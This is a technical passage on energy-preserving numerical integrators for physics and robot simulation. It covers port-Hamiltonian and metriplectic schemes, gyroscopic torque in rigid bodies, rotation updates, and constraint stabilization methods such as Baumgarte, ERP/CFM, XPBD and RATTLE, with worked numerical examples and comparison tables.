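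For a quartic energy, ∇H has degree 3s instead, and the product has degree 4s − 1, so the Gauss formula is no longer exact, however many points the program uses. The one-point method is the implicit midpoint rule, and *Structure-Preserving Nonstandard Finite Difference Methods for Port-Hamiltonian Systems* gives an example where it fails to conserve energy. With H = p²/2 + q⁴/4 and h = 1, the rule takes the state q = 1/2, p = 3/2 to q = 3/2, p = 1/2. The energy rises from 1.14 to 1.39, although the system receives no outside power.

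Kotyczka and Lefèvre proved that no other choice of points gives an exact balance, even for quadratic energy. They also tested Lobatto pairs, a family of symplectic methods for separable energies that samples both ends of the step. For the three-point pair, the difference between the stored and supplied energies shrinks as fast as the method's error. This difference was hardly visible on an oscillator driven by a short pulse of force but clear on a damped oscillator.

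### Machines with joints

A machine's joints add equations that contain no time derivatives, such as the requirement that two links meet at a hinge. The result is a system of differential-algebraic equations, which has the port-Hamiltonian form

W(x)ẋ = (J − R)z + Bu, with Wᵀz = ∇H and y = Bᵀz.

Each joint equation gives W a row of zeros. The power balance still holds because ∇H·ẋ = z·Wẋ. But the rows of zeros mean W has no inverse, so a program cannot calculate z from a discrete gradient in the usual way.

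Kinon, Morandin and Schulze (2025), in *Discrete gradient methods for port-Hamiltonian differential-algebraic equations*, approximate W and z together, and require that

z̄·W̄(x₁ − x₀) = H(x₁) − H(x₀).

This is enough to prove an exact balance for any form of energy. In many models the joint forces are part of x but store no energy, so the program can apply an ordinary discrete gradient to the positions and velocities alone. Kinon and colleagues include a synchronous electrical machine among their examples. Its magnetic energy depends on both the currents and the rotor angle, so the total energy is not quadratic and the midpoint rule would not balance it exactly. In general, the method does not guarantee that the joint equations hold exactly, but a suitable discretization can achieve this for linked bodies.

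In *Port-Hamiltonian multibody dynamics*, Latussek, Kinon and Betsch (2026) keep the simpler midpoint rule and choose coordinates that suit it. They describe each body's orientation by three direction vectors attached to the body, which makes the mass matrix constant and the kinetic energy quadratic but adds six constraints per body. The midpoint rule then gives an exact energy balance if the potential energy is at most quadratic in those coordinates, which is true for uniform gravity but not for a spring with a natural length between two moving points. In a test with two freely flying cylinders, one sliding and turning along the other, energy and angular momentum stayed constant to machine precision.

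### Connecting passive parts

A port-Hamiltonian model of a machine can be assembled from models of its parts. At a joint, the two bodies exert equal and opposite forces, and their attachment points have the same velocity. The power entering one body therefore equals the power leaving the other, and the joint neither stores nor creates energy. The whole machine is passive if each part is passive.

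In a simulation, the powers cancel only if both parts use the same force and the same velocity for the whole step. The unit mass on a spring shows what happens otherwise. Treat the mass and the spring as two parts with their own energies, p²/2 and q²/2. The mass receives a force f and the spring receives a velocity v:

p₁ = p₀ + hf and q₁ = q₀ + hv.

In each step, the mass gains energy hf·p̄ and the spring gains hv·q̄, so the energy balance of each part is exact. If they exchange average values, with f = −q̄ and v = p̄, the two gains cancel and the combined method is the implicit midpoint rule.

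Now suppose that each part uses the other's value from the start of the step, so that f = −q₀ and v = p₀. The two gains add up to

h(p₀q̄ − q₀p̄) = (h²/2)(p₀² + q₀²),

which is h² times the total energy. The combined method is explicit Euler, and the spurious energy comes entirely from the mismatched exchange. A program that links two separate simulators by passing old values between them can have the same problem, even if each simulator is passive.

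Latussek and colleagues show that connecting two parts and then discretizing gives the same result as discretizing each part and then connecting them, if both parts use the same scheme. The repair of replacing h with φ(h) can break this condition. If two lossless parts use different values φ₁ and φ₂, their total energy changes by (φ₂ − φ₁)y₁·y₂ in each step. The connected parts therefore need to share one value of φ or rescale their outputs.

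#### A controller that holds its command

Robot controllers usually run on a digital clock, reading a sensor, calculating a command and holding it until the next reading, a time T later. This creates another mismatch, because the force depends on the velocity at the start of the interval while the work it does depends on the motion throughout the interval.

Suppose a controller is meant to slow a free mass m by applying the force −Kv. If the force followed the velocity continuously, its power would be −Kv², which never adds energy. A sampled controller instead applies −Kv₀ for the whole interval, so

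v₁ = (1 − KT/m)v₀

and the work done on the mass is

−KTv₀ · (v₀ + v₁)/2 = −KTv₀²(1 − KT/2m).

The mass gains energy over the interval when KT is greater than 2m. It reverses direction during the interval, and the held force then pushes it along its new direction. At KT = 3m, every sample doubles the speed and quadruples the energy. Friction in the machine raises the limit on KT. A controller that imitates a spring has a similar problem, as do simulated contact springs.

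The motor supplies this energy, and a physical robot with the same sampling interval would gain it too, so it is not an integration error. An exact energy balance for the mechanical parts therefore does not make the controlled robot passive, but it lets an engineer trace the energy to the motor.

A simulation can still add energy that the real motor would not supply if it updates the command less often than the real controller does. It can also hide a real instability if it calculates the force from the average velocity over the step. Kotyczka and Lefèvre use such an average in their damped examples, so the damping force removes energy at every step size. At KT = 3m with h = T, the simulated mass would keep only 4 percent of its energy per step, while the real mass would quadruple its energy. A real controller cannot use this average because the average depends on motion that has not happened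 yet.

### Keeping the heat in the model

In a port-Hamiltonian model of a machine, friction usually removes energy from the model altogether. A metriplectic model keeps it as heat. Physicists also call this form GENERIC, short for "general equation for the nonequilibrium reversible–irreversible coupling". It needs a second function, the entropy S, which rises by Q/T when a body at absolute temperature T receives a small amount of heat Q. The equations are

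ẋ = L∇E + M∇S.

Here x includes thermal variables as well as positions and momenta, and E is the total energy, including heat. L and M are matrices, unrelated to the Lagrangian and the mass matrix. L is antisymmetric and produces the reversible motion. It must also satisfy the Jacobi identity, a condition on how L varies with the state. M is symmetric, never gives a negative value of v·Mv, and produces friction and heat flow. Two further requirements, called degeneracy conditions, link the two parts:

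L∇S = 0 and M∇E = 0.

The first keeps the reversible part from changing the entropy, and the second keeps the irreversible part from changing the total energy. Energy conservation follows at once:

dE/dt = ∇E·L∇E + ∇E·M∇S = 0 + (M∇E)·∇S = 0.

For the entropy,

dS/dt = ∇S·L∇E + ∇S·M∇S = −(L∇S)·∇E + ∇S·M∇S = ∇S·M∇S ≥ 0.

These are the first and second laws of thermodynamics for a closed system.

#### Friction that warms a sliding block

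A block of mass m slides with momentum p and a friction force of −γp, and all the heat stays in the block. Its state is (p, S), and its total energy is

E = p²/2m + e(S),

where e is the thermal energy. The temperature is T = de/dS, so ∇E = (p/m, T) and ∇S = (0, 1). With no spring or other reversible force, L is zero. The friction matrix is

M = (γ/mT) w wᵀ, with w = (mT, −p).

The product w·∇E is pT − pT = 0, so M∇E = 0 as required. Multiplying M by ∇S gives the equations of motion:

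ṗ = −γp and Ṡ = γp²/(mT).

The heat produced per unit time, TṠ, is γp²/m, which is exactly the rate at which the block loses kinetic energy.

A careless discretization breaks this equality. Suppose a 1 kg block moves at 10 m/s, with γ = 1 per second and h = 0.1 s. Explicit Euler slows it to 9 m/s, removing 9.5 joules of kinetic energy. The heat calculated from the old velocity is 10 joules, so the step creates half a joule of energy. If the friction force and the heat are both calculated from the average of the old and new velocities, the block slows to 9.05 m/s and the 9.07 joules of lost kinetic energy all become heat.

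### Integrators that respect both laws

Ignacio Romero extended the average-velocity calculation to general systems in his energy–entropy–momentum methods. They use discrete gradients of both E and S:

x₁ = x₀ + h(L̄∇̄E + M̄∇̄S), with L̄∇̄S = 0 and M̄∇̄E = 0.

The two proofs above then hold for the finite step, so energy stays constant and entropy never falls. The matrices are hard to construct because they must satisfy the degeneracy conditions with discrete gradients instead of ordinary ones. For the sliding block, w becomes (mT̄, −p̄), where T̄ is the change in thermal energy divided by the change in entropy. *Performance Assessment of Variational Integrators for Thermomechanical Problems* (2016) describes the methods as second-order accurate by design and lists applications to elastic and viscoelastic materials that conduct heat. It also compares these methods with variational integrators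 on two pendulums with thermal effects.

In his review *GENERIC* (2018), Hans Christian Öttinger chose a different property to preserve, asking for an equivalent of symplectic integrators for systems with friction. Under his definition, a GENERIC integrator exactly follows a slightly altered GENERIC system, with a modified energy Ẽ and a modified friction matrix M̃ that satisfy M̃∇Ẽ = 0. The integrator therefore conserves Ẽ exactly and the true energy only approximately. Full integrators of this type may exist only for special systems, and the known example is the damped harmonic oscillator.

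Shang and Öttinger (2018), in *Structure-preserving integrators for dissipative systems based on reversible-irreversible splitting*, developed a more practical version. For a particle in a large heat bath at constant temperature T, one step of their method has three parts:

1. Apply friction for half a step. This multiplies the momentum by e^(−γh/2) and gives the lost kinetic energy to the bath as heat.
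2. Advance the position and momentum by a full Störmer–Verlet step, leaving the entropy unchanged.
3. Apply friction for another half step.

The method needs only one new force calculation per step and doesn't require solving any equations. Its friction parts conserve the true energy exactly, but Störmer–Verlet conserves a modified energy, so the whole step conserves neither exactly.

Shang and Öttinger brought the parts into closer agreement by adjusting the friction. To second order in h, the modified energy of Störmer–Verlet contains the kinetic energy multiplied by

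α(q) = 1 + h²U″(q)/(6m).

They replaced γ by γα and calculated the heat from the modified kinetic energy. The friction parts then conserve the second-order modified energy exactly, and the remaining mismatch comes from higher-order terms. The change also makes the simulated friction slightly wrong, about 4 percent too strong for a spring with hω = 0.5.

For most systems, the Ge–Marsden theorem forces a choice between these approaches. Shang and Öttinger object that discrete gradient methods generally fail to preserve the structure of the reversible part and usually require solving equations. One of their tests, the damped harmonic oscillator, cannot show this loss of structure, because the discrete gradient method there becomes the implicit midpoint rule, which is symplectic when the friction is zero. They report that their own methods control energy and entropy errors better than the alternatives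 they tested. Romero's approach is better suited to checking a simulation for spurious energy, because any imbalance beyond solver and rounding error indicates a mistake.

#### Splitting a system that loses energy

According to Mönch and colleagues, a splitting method keeps a correct energy balance if each piece is a port-Hamiltonian system with the same stored energy, any piece with losses runs only forwards in time, and the program solves each piece exactly or with a method that keeps that piece's energy balance. The requirement to run forwards rules out many high-order methods. Classical splitting methods of order three or higher need some negative substeps, which run backwards in time, and friction run backwards adds energy. Newer methods avoid negative substeps by adding terms calculated from how the pieces interact.

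Mönch and colleagues tested several ways of dividing a model of an electrical circuit that heats up. The electrical variables change much faster than the temperatures, so separating the two made the simulation considerably more efficient by letting the program take small time steps only for the electrical variables. Divisions that destroyed the port-Hamiltonian structure could make the simulated energy behave incorrectly.

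### When heat can be left out

A simulation can omit heat if the motion does not depend on temperature. In the sliding-block example, the equation for p does not contain S, so the port-Hamiltonian model gives the same motion without the thermal equation. The temperature change is also small. Stopping a steel block from 10 m/s releases 50 joules per kilogram, which warms it by about 0.1 °C.

Heat has to stay in the model when it affects the forces. Shang and Öttinger simulate a wall that slides without friction between two containers of gas. As the wall moves, it compresses and warms one gas while the other expands and cools. Heat flows between the gases and changes their pressures, so the wall's oscillation dies away. Without heat flow in the model, the wall would oscillate forever.

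The most likely reason to include heat in a robot simulation is the motors. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4 percent per degree, so a winding that warms by 50 °C wastes about 20 percent more power at the same current. A simulation can usually ignore this over a few steps of walking, but may not be able to over an hour of work.

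## Rotating bodies

A rigid body that spins freely, with no motor, spring or friction, should keep both its energy and its angular momentum. Explicit integrators add energy anyway, because the body's equations of motion contain a term that grows with the square of the spin rate. Many physics engines have avoided the problem by leaving that term out, which makes thrown objects spin unrealistically.

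### Orientation, inertia and Euler's equations

A program can store a body's orientation as a 3 × 3 rotation matrix R, whose columns are the directions of three perpendicular axes fixed in the body. The angular velocity ω is a vector along the axis of rotation whose length is the spin rate in radians per unit of time. The inertia matrix I takes the place of mass, so the angular momentum is L = Iω and the kinetic energy is ½ω·Iω.

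Every rigid body has three perpendicular principal axes. In a frame that turns with the body and lines up with these axes, the inertia tensor I is constant and diagonal. Its three diagonal entries, the principal moments of inertia, measure how hard the body is to spin about each axis. In a fixed frame, I changes as the body turns, so the angular velocity ω usually changes even when the angular momentum L is constant.

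In the body frame, the effect of an applied torque T follows Euler's equations:

Iω̇ + ω × Iω = T.

The quantity τ = −ω × Iω is the gyroscopic torque. It appears because the body frame rotates, not because anything outside the body exerts it. It vanishes when the body spins about a principal axis.

A body can therefore spin steadily about any of its principal axes, but not all of these spins are stable. If I = diag(1, 2, 3) and the body spins about its second axis with a slight tilt, linearizing Euler's equations shows that the tilt grows by a factor of about 38 per revolution. The same tilt would cause only a small wobble in a spin about the first or third axis. This result is the intermediate axis theorem. It explains why a phone tossed with a spin about its intermediate axis flips over in the air. In weightlessness, a body can keep flipping back and forth indefinitely.

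### The energy gained in one explicit step

With no applied torque, explicit Euler computes ω₁ = ω₀ + hI⁻¹τ. The new energy is

½ω₁·Iω₁ = ½ω₀·Iω₀ + hω₀·τ + ½h²τ·I⁻¹τ.

The middle term is zero because τ is perpendicular to ω₀. The last term is positive unless τ is zero, so every step adds energy except in a steady spin about a principal axis.

For I = diag(1, 2, 3) and ω = (1, 1, 1), the gyroscopic torque τ is (−1, 2, −1) and τ·I⁻¹τ is 10/3. With h = 0.01, one explicit Euler step adds about 0.00017 to an energy of 3. After 1,000 steps, in which the body turns less than three times, the energy is about 5 percent too high. On a spring, explicit Euler multiplies the energy by the same factor at every step, but here the factor grows, because doubling the spin makes the energy 4 times larger and the gain per step 16 times larger.

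Semi-implicit Euler produces the same energy gain. It turns the body with the new angular velocity, ω₁, instead of the old one, but turning the body about ω₁ does not change the components of ω₁ in the body frame. *Numerical Methods* (Catto, 2015), a talk for game programmers, shows a spinning capsule becoming unstable under this method.

### Dropping, damping or solving the torque

The simplest fix is to delete the gyroscopic torque. The simulated body then spins at a constant rate about a fixed axis, which keeps its energy exactly constant but lets its angular momentum change. In the example above, L is 22 degrees away from ω, and without the gyroscopic torque it sweeps around ω in a cone once per turn, even though no external torque acts on the body. Catto used this fix for years, and in the game *Diablo 3* it made a creature's staff spin too much. Roblox's *Motion of Spinning Bodies*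 (2020) shows a similar fault under simple Euler integration, where a lamppost keeps spinning on its end instead of falling flat.

Another approach is to store L instead of ω. The program can then keep L exactly constant, but it needs the inertia matrix at the new orientation to find the new ω, and an explicit method has only the matrix at the old orientation. The energy still rises at every step by about as much as before, but it has an upper limit, because a body with a given |L| has the most energy when it spins about its axis of least inertia. The simulated body drifts towards that spin, which in the example would raise its energy from 3 to 7.

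Damping can hide a slow energy gain. Bullet, an open-source physics engine, can remove a fixed fraction of the angular velocity per unit of time, and it also limits rotation to a quarter turn per step. But the fraction of energy that explicit Euler adds grows with the square of the spin rate, so at a high enough spin rate it exceeds any fixed damping. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov) reported that game engines achieved stability through artificial damping, and that Havok and PhysX ignored Coriolis forces, the wider family of velocity-dependent terms.

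The more accurate remedy is to solve for the torque implicitly:

I(ω₁ − ω₀) + hω₁ × Iω₁ = 0.

Taking the dot product with ω₁ shows that the energy now falls by ½h²τ·I⁻¹τ, where τ is evaluated at the end of the step. The error is about the same size as before but has the opposite sign.

Catto, who cites an earlier note by Claude Lacoursière on stabilizing gyroscopic forces, applies this rule to the gyroscopic torque alone and treats all other torques explicitly. Working in the body frame keeps I constant, so the only unknown is ω₁. Write â for the matrix that turns a vector b into a × b. One iteration of Newton's method is then

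ω₁ = ω₀ − J⁻¹(hω₀ × Iω₀), with J = I + h(ω̂₀I − (Iω₀)^),

where the last term is the same kind of matrix built from Iω₀. This takes one 3 × 3 linear solve per body. Bullet's source code contains the same calculation, a version in world coordinates, and an explicit version with a cap on the torque. The body-frame solve has been Bullet's default since version 2.83. A patch on SourceForge made a similar change to the Open Dynamics Engine, where freely rotating bodies with unequal moments of inertia had been gaining energy by default.

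#### Free bodies in MuJoCo

According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), version 3.7.0, released in April 2026, introduced an implicit midpoint rule that conserved a free body's kinetic energy to machine precision. The rule held external forces constant over each step, which made bodies gain energy in contact and in fluids. Version 3.8.1 therefore restricted its use in May, and version 3.11.0 replaced it in July with an implicit solve that also works with contacts and fluids.

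According to MuJoCo's documentation, this solve never increases the kinetic energy of a free body when no force acts on it. Steady spins about principal axes are almost exactly constant, while tumbling loses energy at a rate that scales as (h|ω|)² per step. The treatment applies to the implicit, implicitfast and discrete options. The plain Euler option quickly diverges on MuJoCo's own example of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope. The documentation recommends fourth-order Runge–Kutta for long simulations of tumbling bodies that should conserve energy.

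The claim that energy never increases holds at ordinary step sizes but can fail at larger ones, because the solve uses only one Newton iteration. For a body with I = diag(1, 2, 3) spinning almost exactly about its intermediate axis, the formula above can add energy once the body turns more than about 50 degrees per step, or about 14 revolutions per second with h = 0.01 seconds.

### Keeping an orientation a rotation

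The program must also update the orientation, which obeys Ṙ = Rω̂. An ordinary integrator would add hRω̂ to R, but the sum is generally not a rotation matrix. Each step stretches the body at right angles to its rotation axis by a factor of √(1 + h²|ω|²). If h|ω| is 0.1, the body is 145 times too wide after 1,000 steps, the same factor by which explicit Euler widened the swing of the spring.

Many engines instead store the orientation as a unit quaternion, which is four numbers whose squares add up to 1. A turn by θ about the unit vector u corresponds to (cos(θ/2), u sin(θ/2)). Adding the change from each time step makes the quaternion too long, so programs usually rescale it. This restores a valid orientation but shortens the turn from h|ω| to 2 arctan(h|ω|/2). *A Versatile Quaternion-based Constrained Rigid Body Dynamics* also updates by addition, but enforces the unit length as a constraint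 inside an implicit solve.

Lie group integrators avoid the problem by multiplying instead of adding. A Lie group is a smooth set of transformations, such as the rotations, in which combining any two members gives another member. These integrators convert hω into a rotation and multiply:

R₁ = R₀ exp(hω̂).

For a turn by θ = h|ω| about the unit axis u, Rodrigues' formula gives the exponential as

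exp(θû) = 1 + sin θ û + (1 − cos θ) û²,

where the first 1 stands for the identity matrix. The product of two rotations is a rotation, so R stays valid up to rounding error. DART updates its rotational joints with this exponential map.

The Cayley map is an alternative that needs no sines or cosines:

cay(hω̂) = (1 − hω̂/2)⁻¹(1 + hω̂/2).

It also always gives a rotation, but it turns the body too little, by exactly as much as the rescaled quaternion does. The implicit midpoint rule lags in the same way on a spring.

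The same issue arises along the length of a flexible body. Xun and colleagues describe an early rod model that interpolated between the orientations of neighbouring cross-sections by ordinary addition, so it failed a basic test that involved moving the whole rod rigidly. Interpolating along the shortest path between rotations fixed this.

### Conserving angular momentum

A simulation can keep the rotation matrix R valid and still turn the body incorrectly. For example, the method that stores the angular momentum L and uses the old inertia matrix gains energy even when it updates R with an exact exponential.

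A variational integrator for rotations starts from a discrete Lagrangian that depends only on the relative rotation between two successive orientations. Rotating both orientations together leaves this relative rotation unchanged, so by the discrete Noether theorem the integrator exactly conserves angular momentum in the world frame. The standard example for a free rigid body is the discrete Moser–Veselov algorithm.

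Suppose that the body turns by θ about u during a step, and let ψ = u sin(θ/2) and c = cos(θ/2). The angular momenta at the two ends of the step, each in the body frame of that moment, are

L_start = (2/h)(cIψ + ψ × Iψ) and L_end = (2/h)(cIψ − ψ × Iψ).

These two vectors are identical in world coordinates. The program finds the next turn by setting that turn's L_start equal to the previous step's L_end, which gives three equations for the three components of ψ. *Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) uses an equation for each body's rotation that reduces to exactly this one when there are no torques or joints.

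The algorithm also conserves a free body's energy exactly. The two momenta differ only in the sign of the term ψ × Iψ. This sign affects only one term in the energy ½L·I⁻¹L, and that term is proportional to ψ·(ψ × Iψ), which is zero.

The algorithm is also symplectic, so it has all the properties that the Ge–Marsden theorem usually prevents a method from combining. This is possible because a free body's conserved quantities determine the path of L in the body frame. A constant |L| confines L to a sphere and a constant energy confines it to an ellipsoid, so L must follow one of the curves where the two surfaces meet. The algorithm therefore gets the path of L through the body exactly right, but it can make errors in the timing and in the body's angle about the direction of L, which is fixed in space. In a steady spin, each step turns the body by arcsin(h|ω|), where ω is I⁻¹L. That is 5 percent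 too far at h|ω| = 0.5, and the equation has no solution when h|ω| exceeds 1.

Energy would no longer be conserved exactly if gravity acted on an off-centre body or a motor drove it. The variational derivation still applies, with its usual momentum balance.

### Tests on the intermediate axis

A spin about the intermediate axis is a demanding test because the true motion flips repeatedly and depends on both conserved quantities, energy and angular momentum. *Stability of rigid body motion through an extended intermediate axis theorem* (Leine, Capobianco and colleagues, 2021) reports this test on a 3 × 2 × 1 metre block spinning at 10 radians per second, with a time step of h = 0.01 seconds. Catto ran a similar test with three treatments of the torque.

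| Test | Method | Energy | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catto | Explicit Euler | grows without limit | unstable |
| Catto | Torque dropped | constant | no tumbling |
| Catto | Implicit, one Newton iteration | falls | tumbles |
| Leine and colleagues | Energy-conserving explicit scheme | constant | settles on the axis of least inertia |
| Leine and colleagues | Implicit midpoint, corrected orientation | constant | keeps flipping back and forth |

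The energy-conserving explicit scheme, which came from a program that simulates rockfalls, fails even on a stable spin. When Leine and colleagues started the block spinning almost exactly about its axis of greatest inertia, it left that axis after about 10 seconds and ended up spinning about its axis of least inertia. The scheme conserved energy exactly throughout, but the block's final spin had 38 percent less angular momentum than its initial one. A smaller time step only delayed the change.

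Their replacement applies the implicit midpoint rule to Euler's equations, conserving energy and the magnitude of L. It then turns the body at the average angular velocity and adds a small corrective rotation to keep L fixed in the world frame. They chose this over the discrete Moser–Veselov algorithm (which they note is equivalent to the constraint method RATTLE for a rigid body) and an energy–momentum method by Simo and Wong. Both alternatives couple angular velocity and orientation more tightly, which makes them harder to combine with the program's specialized contact and drag laws.

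Disc-shaped rocks tend to roll downhill on their edges like wheels, spinning about their axis of greatest inertia. The old scheme made them tumble erratically and stop too soon, so it understated the area at risk. In 1,000 simulated falls down a real slope near Davos, the new scheme raised the rocks' mean kinetic energy from 97 to 132 kilojoules and took about twice as long to run. The wheel-like rolling agrees with field observations, but Leine and colleagues left a full comparison with real rockfalls to later work.

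Roblox solved a different midpoint equation for a T-shaped handle, with the angular momentum L fixed and the rotation during each step as the unknown. The energy error reached about 0.3 percent and did not grow. Repeated substitution converged only for slow spins, and Newton's method also failed for some fast ones, so the program splits a step into smaller ones when the spin is fast or the moments of inertia are very unequal. Roblox's engine uses a trapezoidal rule because Newton's method converges for a much wider range of spins with it. The energy errors are similar.

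## Joints and other constraints

A simulator can represent a jointed machine using joint coordinates, such as hinge angles, so that the links cannot separate. Or it can give every body its own position and orientation and calculate the forces that hold the bodies together. With this second method, integration errors can pull the joints open. This effect is called constraint drift, and the usual corrections for it can add or remove energy.

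### Two descriptions of a pendulum

The simplest jointed machine is a mass on a rigid rod. In joint coordinates, its only variable is the rod's angle, so no integrator can change the rod's length.

The other description uses the mass's position vector q, measured from the pivot, and adds a constraint. For a rod of length 1, the constraint is g(q) = (|q|² − 1)/2 = 0. The equation of motion becomes

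Mq̈ = −∇U(q) − G(q)ᵀλ,

where G is the matrix of derivatives of g. The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the size of the constraint force. For the rod, G is q itself, so the force acts along the rod.

To find λ, we differentiate the constraint twice. The first derivative gives ġ = q·v = 0, so the velocity is at right angles to the rod. An ideal rod therefore does no work. The second derivative gives |v|² + q·q̈ = 0. For a unit mass without gravity, this means λ = |v|²/|q|², which gives the usual centripetal force.

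### How the rod changes length

A program that uses this value of λ enforces only g̈ = 0. The exact solutions are g = g₀ + ġ₀t, so once ġ contains an error, the rod's length keeps changing.

Suppose the mass circles the pivot at speed 1 without gravity, and the program uses semi-implicit Euler:

v_new = v − hλq and q_new = q + hv_new.

At first, the squared length of the rod falls by about h² per step. The force points at the pivot, so angular momentum stays constant and the mass speeds up as the rod shortens. With h = 0.01, the rod is 23 percent too short and the energy 69 percent too high after the time ten turns should take. If the simulation continues, the rod settles at 71 percent of its original length with twice the original energy, and a smaller step only delays this.

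Game engines usually enforce the velocity condition instead, choosing an impulse that makes q·v_new = 0. The mass then moves along the tangent, so by Pythagoras the rod gets longer at every step. After the same time, the rod is 23 percent too long and the system has lost a third of its energy.

Jointed links can still drift apart under a higher-order integrator. In *Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates*, Brüdigam, Sosnowski and colleagues (2023) simulated three links joined in a closed loop, using a time step of 0.01 seconds. The links drifted apart under a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method.

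### Baumgarte stabilization

Baumgarte's remedy replaces g̈ = 0 with

g̈ + 2αġ + β²g = 0.

The error now behaves like a damped spring and returns toward zero. If α = β, it returns as fast as possible without oscillating. For the circling mass, the new terms change the multiplier to λ = (|v|² + 2αq·v + β²g)/|q|². Each step still adds a small error, so g settles near −αh|v|²/β² instead of zero. With α = β = 10 and h = 0.01, the rod stays 0.1 percent too short and the energy 0.2 percent too high.

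Larger gains reduce that remaining error, but the step size limits how large they can be. For small errors, the semi-implicit rule is stable only if β²h² < 4 − 4αh. When α = β, hβ must be below 0.83. Above that limit, the corrections make the error grow.

Game engines use a simpler form, which sets a target for the new velocity:

ġ_new = −(ERP/h)g.

The error reduction parameter, ERP, is the fraction of the error that the program tries to remove in one step. Box2D (2024), Catto's comparison of eight constraint solvers, uses 0.2. In the semi-implicit rule, correcting the error this way is equivalent to using Baumgarte's equation with α = 1/(2h) and β = √ERP/h, so a fixed ERP makes the correction stiffer as the step h shrinks. The method is still in commercial use as part of Havok's production solver (Havok, 2026).

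#### The work done by the correction

The power of a constraint force is −λġ, which is zero while the joint holds. During a correction ġ is not zero, so the force does work. For a joint with an effective mass of 1 kg and a gap of 1 cm, a correction with ERP = 0.2 at 60 steps per second closes the gap at 0.12 m/s and adds 0.007 joules. At 1,000 steps per second, the speed is 2 m/s and the added energy is 2 joules. If an integration error caused the gap, this energy has no source in the model.

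A joint removes most of this energy again, because the target speed falls as the gap closes, but some may already have passed to other bodies. A contact that pushes overlapping bodies apart cannot remove the energy this way, because it cannot pull them back. Simulated creatures in a Baumgarte-stabilized engine evolved to exploit such corrections.

ETH Zurich set ERP to zero for most tests in its benchmark of robotics simulators, reasoning that the artificial force preserves neither energy nor momentum. For a joint between two free bodies, however, the force does preserve linear momentum, because the two impulses are equal and opposite. Angular momentum can change, because the impulses on a separated joint act at two different points and may exert a net torque. The benchmark also found that a nonzero ERP greatly reduced penetration between bodies.

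#### Soft constraints

Many engines pair ERP with a second parameter, constraint force mixing (CFM), which lets a joint give way in proportion to the force F on it:

ġ_new + (ERP/h)g + CFM·F = 0.

Catto (2011), in *Soft Constraints*, recalls finding formulas for both parameters in the Open Dynamics Engine manual and taking them for guesswork. They follow from applying implicit Euler to a spring of stiffness k with a damper c. The force is then F = −k(g + hġ_new) − cġ_new, and rearranging gives

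ERP = hk/(hk + c) and CFM = 1/(hk + c).

The joint is therefore a spring and damper with the stability of implicit Euler. It can store energy, so an integration error that pulls the joint apart leaves energy in the spring.

Box2D adds a step called relaxation. The program solves the joints with the correction, moves the bodies, and then solves the joints again without it, so the correcting speed does not carry over. Version 3.0 adopted a solver of this kind that takes several small steps per frame. Box2D (2024), the release announcement, calls it more stable than the old solver in almost every way, though slightly worse at vertical stacks. Catto based the comparison on videos of demanding scenes rather than energy measurements.

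### Moving the bodies without changing their velocities

Correcting positions separately also avoids the added speed. The program calculates temporary pseudo-velocities, uses them to close the gaps and then discards them. Engine developers often call this a split impulse. Box2D used such a position solver from 2007 until version 3.0 replaced it. With this kind of solver, bodies that overlap at the start separate gently instead of flying apart. The correction doesn't change kinetic energy but can add potential energy. For example, raising a 10 kg body by 1 mm adds 0.1 joules.

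Position correction can also make a moving joint lose energy. When the program pulls the circling mass back to the right radius without changing its velocity, the mass loses angular momentum. Part of the velocity now points along the rod, and the next velocity solve removes it. With h = 0.01, after the time ten turns should take, the rod has exactly the right length but the mass has lost 39 percent of its energy. With an ERP of 0.2, the mass loses only 0.05 percent. Split impulses are safer when a large error appears suddenly, but the cruder ERP method is far more accurate for this smooth motion.

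Extended position-based dynamics (XPBD), another solver in Catto's comparison, moves the bodies onto the constraint and then calculates each velocity from the distance moved. With a perfectly rigid rod it loses 56 percent, because it pushes the mass along the direction the rod has at the end of the step. SHAKE avoids this loss by using the rod's direction at the start of the step.

### SHAKE and RATTLE

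Ryckaert, Ciccotti and Berendsen introduced SHAKE in 1977 to simulate molecules with fixed bond lengths. It adds constraint forces to Störmer–Verlet. Andersen's RATTLE (1983) also corrects the velocity. One RATTLE step goes as follows:

1. Apply half a kick, including a constraint impulse along the old constraint direction: p_half = p₀ − (h/2)[∇U(q₀) + G(q₀)ᵀλ].
2. Drift for the whole step: q₁ = q₀ + hM⁻¹p_half. Choose λ so that g(q₁) = 0.
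3. Apply the second half kick along the new constraint direction: p₁ = p_half − (h/2)[∇U(q₁) + G(q₁)ᵀμ]. Choose μ so that G(q₁)M⁻¹p₁ = 0.

Step 2 is the position projection and step 3 is the velocity projection. For a pendulum, the first impulse adjusts the mass's velocity so that free flight ends exactly one rod length from the pivot. The second removes the velocity along the rod. McLachlan, Modin and colleagues (2012), in *Geometric Generalisations of SHAKE and RATTLE*, show that SHAKE and RATTLE are essentially the same method, because the first impulse of the next step cancels the effect of the velocity projection. They therefore compute the same positions, but only RATTLE's velocities satisfy the constraint.

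RATTLE keeps the rod's length and the circling mass's speed exactly constant. Each step turns the rod by arcsin(h) instead of h, the same timing error that the discrete Moser–Veselov algorithm has in a steady spin.

#### Why the two projections are symplectic

The impulses preserve the symplectic sum of areas, even though the size of each one depends on the state. A kick of −λ∇g changes that sum by a term proportional to the variation in g across the patch of states. Every state in the patch satisfies g = 0, so the term vanishes even if λ varies. Both of RATTLE's constraint impulses act at positions on the constraint surface, along the gradient there, and an ordinary Störmer–Verlet step separates them. The whole step is therefore symplectic on the surface of states that satisfy both the position and the velocity constraint, a result Leimkuhler and Skeel first proved in 1994.

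A simple projection lacks this property. Suppose the program moves the mass as if there were no rod, then puts it at the nearest point on the circle and removes the velocity along the rod. This satisfies the constraints exactly, but at speed 1 with h = 0.1 it shrinks small areas by 1.5 percent per step and loses 1 percent of the energy in the first step. If the program includes the centripetal force before projecting, the constraints still hold exactly, but the first step adds 1 percent to the energy.

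The table compares these methods on the circling mass after the time of ten turns, with h = 0.01.

| Treatment of the rod | Length error | Energy error |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration condition only | −23% | +69% |
| Velocity condition only | +23% | −33% |
| Baumgarte, α = β = 10 | −0.1% | +0.2% |
| Velocity condition with ERP = 0.2 | +0.03% | −0.05% |
| Velocity condition with separate position correction | 0 | −39% |
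| XPBD, rigid rod | 0 | −56% |
| Acceleration condition, then projection | 0 | +169% |
| RATTLE | 0 | 0 |

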